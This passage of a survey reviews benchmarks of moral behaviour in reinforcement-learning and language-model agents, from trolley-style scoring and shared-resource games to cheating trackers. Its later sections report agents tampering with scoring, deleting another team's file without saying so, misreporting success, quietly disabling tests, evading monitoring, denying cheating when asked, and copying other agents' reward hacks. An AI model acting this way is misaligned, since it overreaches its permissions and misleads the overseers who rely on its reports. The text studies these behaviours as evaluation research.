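where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200 and 1. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm then adds 2 to the weighted sum, while perfect compliance with the lower norm adds only 1.

In the scenario PushOrSwitch, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can let it run, switch it to a track where it kills three, or push one bystander in front of it. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as a push. The other tells the agent to minimise harm, and its score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. Switching the trolley therefore scores (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 201 = 0.997 if the ban on personal harm ranks first. The other scores follow in the same way:

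| Action | Deaths | "No personal harm" first | "Minimise harm" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In both columns, the scores put the actions in the right order for that column's ranking. But when "no personal harm" is ranked first, saving two lives raises the score by only 0.002. An agent that lets five people die without touching the lever scores 0.995, which a reader might take to mean that it behaved almost perfectly.

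The small difference also affects comparisons between agents that make occasional mistakes. Suppose one agent does nothing in 100 episodes, so 500 people die. Another pulls the switch 99 times and pushes the bystander once, so 298 die. The passive agent scores 0.995 and the other 0.987. Someone who thinks a push is worse than any number of deaths would accept this ranking, but most people who dislike pushing probably hold a weaker view. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms matter equally.

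### How the baseline agents did

Rosen and colleagues trained four agents and compared them with one that moved at random. All four use policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's policy directly:

- **Plain PPO** learns only from the task reward.
- **Shaped PPO** learns from the task reward minus a weighted moral cost.
- **PPO-Lagrangian** uses the Lagrangian method to cap the moral cost.
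- **CPO**, or constrained policy optimisation, also has a cap, but limits each update to the policy to try to stay within it.

The agents faced four rankings of norms, some of which included avoiding harm to the agent itself. The published results cover 14 combinations of ranking and scenario, including these:

| Scenario and top norm | Shaped PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Plain PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
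| PushOrSwitch, no personal harm | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| PushOrSwitch, fewest humans harmed | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.249 |
| Standard switch, fewest humans harmed | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Push or switch with self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |
| Push with self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.977 | 0.792 | 0.266 | 0.071 | 0.818 |

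Shaped PPO had the highest score in all 14 rows. However, its moral cost came from the same norms and weights as the final score, so it was trained on the criteria used to evaluate it. The result shows that PPO can learn to lower this cost, but not that the agent would respect the norms in a world where nobody had calculated the cost for it.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian trained on the same cost and still did worse. The random agent beat CPO in the two self-sacrifice scenarios above, and beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13 of the 14 rows. It may have done well at self-sacrifice because it rarely pushes anyone and sometimes moves into the trolley's path, which an agent that pursues the task reward learns to avoid.

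The caps may also have been a poor fit. Both capped algorithms trained with a cost limit of zero, which no policy can meet in PushOrSwitch because somebody always dies. Rosen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom benchmarked methods based on strict rankings, but they don't include one in their own baselines, even though such a method best matches their scoring rule.

The moral cost has two weaknesses as a training signal. First, it can give the agent too little reason to prevent deaths. In PushOrSwitch with "no personal harm" ranked first, if the cost is scaled to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 50, the weight used for shaped PPO, letting five people die instead of three loses the agent only about 0.1 points. That is no more than it loses by taking one extra step, so it has almost no reason to walk to the lever. Second, the moral cost counts a forbidden act only the first time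 it occurs in an episode. After one push, further pushes add no penalty under that norm, though any deaths still count under the norm to minimise harm.

Scores for separate norms are more informative than the total because they show differences in agents' priorities. When the ranking included the agent's own safety, agents trained with CPO or shaped PPO protected humans almost perfectly and sacrificed themselves, while agents trained with plain PPO did the reverse. However, each world contains only one learning agent. The people and trolleys follow a script, so they can't exploit a moral agent or learn from its example.

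### Cleanup and Harvest

The most common worlds with several learners are Cleanup and Harvest, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes as standard benchmarks. In both, agents earn a point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow only while a river is clean enough. Cleaning it takes time away from collecting apples and earns no reward, so each agent has an incentive to leave the work to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip completely never recovers. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* points out that in Cleanup a few agents can do the work that benefits everyone, while in Harvest every agent has to resist the temptation to overharvest.

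Return alone doesn't show who cooperates, so *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games, adds a separate count for each game. In Cleanup it counts the river tiles that agents clean, and in Harvest it counts the apples left on the map. These counts should be read alongside the return, because a group that collected no apples would get the best possible count in Harvest.

Even a sustainable orchard may not be a sign of good behaviour. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier work on Harvest, agents eventually learned to fire a beam that temporarily removes rivals from play. The apples could then grow back because fewer agents were harvesting them, not because any agent held back.

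Division of labour causes a similar problem in Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained pairs of agents and found that in most pairs from one baseline, one agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples. Agents rewarded for altruism and fairness did better than both baselines on all four group measures. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also used Cleanup to study how a fairness goal works at different levels of altruism.

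### When the rules are hidden

An agent can do well in a familiar game by learning a routine that fails elsewhere. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides some of the rules and changes them between episodes. In its version of Cleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In its version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how quickly it grows back. The rules stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents keep notes between trials.

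The study tested eight language models in teams of five copies, with three sets of rules per game. It measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with

effective number of cleaners = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the work. Equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, the result is 2.5.

For nearly every model, this number fell from trial to trial. A fall could mean that agents were specialising or that some had stopped contributing, so Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and returns high. Four other models, including GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

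In Harvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5's agents kept the orchard alive longest, but they showed less restraint after the second trial, when they concluded that others would take whatever they left.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team gathered more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did with the weaker models.

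These results show that an agent's behaviour among copies of itself can poorly predict how it behaves in a mixed group. They are weaker evidence about the models' values, because the agents observed and optimised only their own rewards, they could not talk to each other, and eating quickly makes sense for an agent whose neighbours strip the trees. Each game also had only three sets of rules, which is few for ranking models with similar results.

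### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Each test, or scenario, combines a physical world with a background population of ready-made agents. Researchers train their own agents, the focal population, and then place them among the background population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios, and the suite has since grown to more than 250.

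In a contest based on Melting Pot, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios. The score was the average return of the focal agents, adjusted so that anything above 1 beat the best existing baseline. Because the score excluded the background agents' return, an entry that exploited them could still score well, so the contest tested social skill more than morality.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the highest-scoring entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each entry's scores to estimate its abilities, along with a "base chance" of doing well where a demand was absent. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity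 and following conventions.

The contest's organisers reported that the winner had used a hand-written policy tailored to each world. Based on this and the base chances, Tešić and colleagues suspected that leading teams had gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't require cooperation.

The hand-written winner is good evidence that a high score need not reflect general social ability. The base chances are less convincing because of how the model works. It multiplies one factor for each of seven demands, using the entry's ability θ if the demand is present and its base chance ρ if it is absent. In a scenario with two demands, the predicted score is

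θ₁ × θ₂ × ρ⁵.

An entry that is competent everywhere will therefore tend to get a high base chance, even if it also does well where cooperation matters. The labels are also doubtful, because after removing duplicates, the researchers dropped six of the 13 remaining demands when they found that scores were no lower with those demands present. Tešić and colleagues recommend better labels for future contests.

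### Does an agent still help when helping costs more?

An agent may help others only because helping requires little sacrifice. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) tried to detect this from behaviour alone, by increasing the sacrifice and observing when the agent stopped helping. They compare such an agent to a charity volunteer who goes home as soon as their date leaves, and was probably there to impress the date rather than to help.

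Their world, adapted from Melting Pot, has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick any fruit and eat it. The short agent can't reach the trees and can digest only yellow fruit, which the tall agent can't tell from red. An act of help has three steps:

1. The short agent tries to pick a yellow fruit and fails.
2. The tall agent picks that fruit and drops it.
3. The short agent picks it up and eats it.

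To make moving between the red and yellow patches harder, the researchers put a desert without fruit between them. During training, its width was 0 or an odd number up to 15. In the test, it ranged from 0 to 20 in steps of two, so the agents had to adapt because every width except 0 was new to them.

The tall agent's reward was

own reward − β × max(0, own recent reward − short agent's recent reward),

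so a larger β made it more averse to being ahead. Agent A had a β of 0.75, agent B 0.5 and agent C 0.25. As the desert widened, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

Mao and colleagues do not conclude that agent A is the most moral. To do so, they would need to show both that its help is less sensitive to cost and that it still responds to cost when nothing moral is at stake. They didn't test the second condition. Agent A might cross any desert out of habit, and they think these agents would probably behave the same way if the short agent were gone.

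The formula may also make crossing the desert a smaller sacrifice than the researchers intended. "Recent reward" fades by only 2.5% per step, so a fruit continues to count long after the agent eats it. If the tall agent stays ahead, each fruit earns it 1 point but adds a total penalty of β / 0.025, ignoring discounting, which is 10 points for C and 30 for A. The agent is supposed to sacrifice the fruit it misses on the way, but while it is ahead, eating that fruit would lose it points overall.

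When researchers know the reward function, the test mostly recovers a number they chose themselves. The method would be more useful for agents from outside developers, whose reward functions nobody else can inspect, but it would first need a comparison with a morally neutral task.

### Which methods have faced which tests

Researchers have compared methods directly in a few simulated worlds. One is MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with labels for unethical actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses it to compare penalties during training, ethical instructions to a language model, and steering a trained agent's choices while it plays. Several other methods have mainly been evaluated with tests that their inventors built. Studies of moral rewards and studies of norms both use the prisoner's dilemma, but with different payoffs and measures, so even those results are hard to compare.

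| Method | Worlds built or adapted for it | Worlds where another method has also run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning values from people | Firefighters, Roadworld, MORAL's grids | Pac-Man |
| Moral rewards based on ethical theories | Populations that choose partners | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Altruism and fairness rewards | Tall and short fruit-pickers | Cleanup, Harvest |
| Ethical environments | Public civility game, street grid | Ethical Gathering Game |
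| Weighted penalties | – | Craftax, MoralityGym, MACHIAVELLI |
| Caps on average violations or cost | – | Craftax, MoralityGym |
| Budgets for each episode | – | Craftax |
| Strict rankings | Taxi grid | Ethical Gathering Game |
| Logical supervisors | – | Pac-Man |
| Reasoning unit with default rules | Bridge | – |
| Judging agents | Smart grid | – |
| Reputation | Lawn grid, traffic junction | – |
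| Choosing or searching for norms | Tax society, airport border | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Steering at test time | – | MACHIAVELLI |

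## Tests of language-model agents

Most of the agents in these simulated worlds began training with no concept of harm or fairness. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about theft, promises and cruelty, and can usually explain why stealing is wrong before it receives any moral reward. Researchers can therefore test it without further training by describing a situation in words. They mostly want to know whether it acts on the values it can describe, especially when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

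### Text games with moral labels

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test built from 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often don't penalize cruelty and sometimes reward it. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

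A team of students labelled the games by spending six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where a player could do something morally significant. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder rates 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act with a bad side counts as bad, even if the circumstances could justify it. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) notes that fantastical plots make harm difficult to rate, and it added judgements from crowd workers who read 210 of the scenes in context.

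The baseline agent, CALM, uses a small language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained to judge everyday moral situations. If this model rates a command as immoral, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value, which effectively bans it. Another version used the true labels instead. The immorality score adds up the severity of all harmful acts against others:

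| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100% |

Adding the conscience to CALM reduced immorality by 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% in their text, perhaps because CALM's immorality score is about 65% higher without the conscience than with it. Two of the 25 games account for about half of the reduction. The conscience scored each command without information about the scene, so it couldn't distinguish taking one's own lamp from taking somebody else's.

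Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that agents could behave better without losing performance. Their evidence covers only the small part of each game that the agents could play, since no agent earned 4% of the points. The walkthroughs avoid most needless harm and still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing the games probably requires some immoral acts.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the agent picks from a list of options. Language models labelled the games' half a million scenes for ethical violations, harm to others and attempts to gain power. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, and steering the agents reduced the harm. Using models as labellers makes such a large test affordable, but an agent built on a similar model may miss the same problems as the labeller.

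### Sharing a fishery

Both sets of games test one agent at a time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests groups, to which Rehm later added laws. Five agents that run on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses.

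Five agents can each take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake, so each gets 120 tons over a year. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get nothing more. The same arithmetic applies in two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model. A group survived if its resource lasted 12 months:

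| Model | Runs survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 |

GovSim measures foresight and arithmetic as well as morality, so the failures don't prove that the models were selfish. Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent has to leave fish in the lake to maximize its long-term catch. When the researchers asked the models individually how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also kept the shared resource going for longer.

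The best-known result concerns universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Researchers added a warning to each agent's memory that the shared resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups with this warning survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. But the warning also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them could not work out. Giving agents only the sustainable amount would show how much of the improvement came from the moral idea.

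Newer models still struggle to share resources, as the failures in Rehm's fishing communities and in the Harvest tests by Guo and colleagues showed.

### Business decisions with moral stakes

In GovSim, restraint is both moral and, in the long run, profitable. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, designed a test called MoralSim in which the moral choice always costs the agent something. In one version, the model plays the head of a technology company that can train its product on data that either respects or violates users' privacy. Its competitor has the same choice. With 100 new users in a month, the companies would gain:

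| | Competitor respects privacy | Competitor violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Company respects privacy** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **Company violates privacy** | 75, 25 | 30, 30 |

When both violate privacy, the resulting scandal reduces the number of new users to 60, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In a second context, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In a third, two competitors can make a household cleaner by either a cheap process that harms the environment or a safe one. Each context also has a version based on the public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that grows and is then split equally. If there are two players and the pool grows by half, each player receives 0.75 for every unit paid in, so the payer loses 0.25 but the pair gains 0.5 overall.

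Backmann and colleagues tested nine models against programmed opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money that it paid in:

| Model | Morality score without a moral context | Morality score with a moral context | Survival in rounds that put it at risk |
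|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 72.0% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% |

The last column covers games with a moral context. Every model behaved more morally when the game was described as having moral stakes, but none was consistently moral. All scored lower when their survival was at risk. Most were best at honouring the contract and worst at protecting privacy, perhaps because they treated a partner better than a competitor. These were off-the-shelf models, without the fine-tuning on moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues tried.

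The score also penalizes retaliation. An agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent would score nearly 100% against the cooperator and nearly 0% against the defector, or about 50% overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8% and matched its opponent's previous move 76% of the time, so some of its apparently immoral choices may have been retaliation. Retaliation is arguably fair against a partner who has broken a contract, but it is harder to defend in the other two contexts, where it harms users or the environment.

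### Moral judgement alone and in groups

MoralSim's agents could not talk to each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied how discussion affects moral judgement. They asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement, and reflected on it privately.

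After discussion, the models rated direct harm as more acceptable. The estimated effect was 0.59 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high as for a model on its own. All six models shifted, although for GPT-4.1 the effect was significant only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings for dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

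Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study attributes this to people paying more attention to consequences. The models seem to differ. On a questionnaire that measures two sides of utilitarian thinking, five of the six models became significantly more willing to use harm as a means. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that the model groups became more impartial, giving more equal weight to everyone's welfare. Their results for individual models contradict this, because impartiality fell significantly in three and did not rise significantly in any.

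Whether the shift is a problem depends on the value the designer wants. A utilitarian might welcome it, but a hospital would not want its advisory agents to talk each other into sacrificing a patient. The experiment doesn't show that being in a group caused the shift, because the lone models did not go through six rounds of argument. A model that debated with itself for six rounds would be a better comparison.

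### Conduct on working tasks

Agents at work are more likely to face a task they could appear to finish by cheating than a dilemma about whether to push somebody off a bridge. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

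In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, technically reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
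|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating rates among Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so models from the same developer can behave very differently.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent would avoid flattering its user, leave fish for others, or honour a contract that its partner had broken. Gray Swan has separate tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are tricks that steer people against their own interests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns, where lower is better.

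### Sensitivity to wording

A language model's score on a test can depend on how its instructions are worded. Backmann and colleagues checked this by rewording two of their scenarios in three ways each. The morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that wording had little effect, but the check covered only two models and a few of the 32 set-ups.

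Changes in content have much larger effects. Adding a moral context raised GPT-4o's score by 48 points, and adding one sentence about duty or self-interest greatly changed how Rehm's agents voted on their own exile.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions could stop cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test.

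In four models, stricter instructions seemed to increase cheating. This finding is less certain because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. A model that cheated in two more of its 23 runs under the stricter instructions may have done so by chance.

### Stated judgement and action

A model's answers to moral questions can be a poor predictor of its actions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted it as cheating if a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used another language model to search the models' reasoning and actions for cheating. This search may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

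Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

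Both models might have scored well on a questionnaire about whether to follow the rules. The ratings that Keshmirian and colleagues collected have a similar limit, because they show what models call acceptable after a discussion but not what they would do. MoralSim comes closer to measuring action, since each choice changes the payoffs and the opponent can see it, but the model is still deciding for an imaginary company.

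### Recognising the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The trolley dilemmas are famous, so a model has probably seen the problems and the standard answers in training. MoralSim's scenarios are new, but they label one option as "privacy-violating", which makes it fairly obvious what the researchers are looking for. In real work, an agent would more often be told to attract users and would have to notice the privacy problem itself.

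Recognizing a test could raise or lower a model's score. The model might choose the moral option because its choices are being judged, or it might treat the scenario as a game and play to win. A low score in MoralSim could therefore mean that the model puts profit above privacy, or that it treats the users as fictional.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data and models are less likely to have memorised the answers. A situation may still seem artificial to the model, however. Records of real work avoid that problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others reasoned that they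 shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

In real sessions, researchers can't control which tasks each model gets, so a model may have a low rate of misconduct because its users gave it fewer opportunities to misbehave.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Other agents can improve an agent's behaviour or make it worse. In GovSim, groups that could not talk overused their resource by 22% more than groups that could, and most conversations settled on a sustainable limit. Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to learn to cooperate, then added a greedy newcomer. In one run, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less. But overall, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal.

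*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spreads among agents that share their work. Its 17 experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat partly because it shows them what the checker allows, but that can't be the only reason, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared work to copy. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

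In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours might behave alike for other reasons, so the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect. Similar behaviour has occurred outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a July 2026 incident in which METR and Redwood Research found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined in misconduct.

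These results make a low individual cheating rate less reassuring. Suppose that 256 agents each have a 0.8% chance of cheating, the rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.992²⁵⁶ = 0.87.

One cheat may be enough to influence the agents that see it. A model that rarely cheats may be less likely to copy others, but testing single agents can't show this. It isn't enough for a monitor to reject the cheat, since 34% of agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The monitor may also have to remove the cheat from the shared record before other agents read it.
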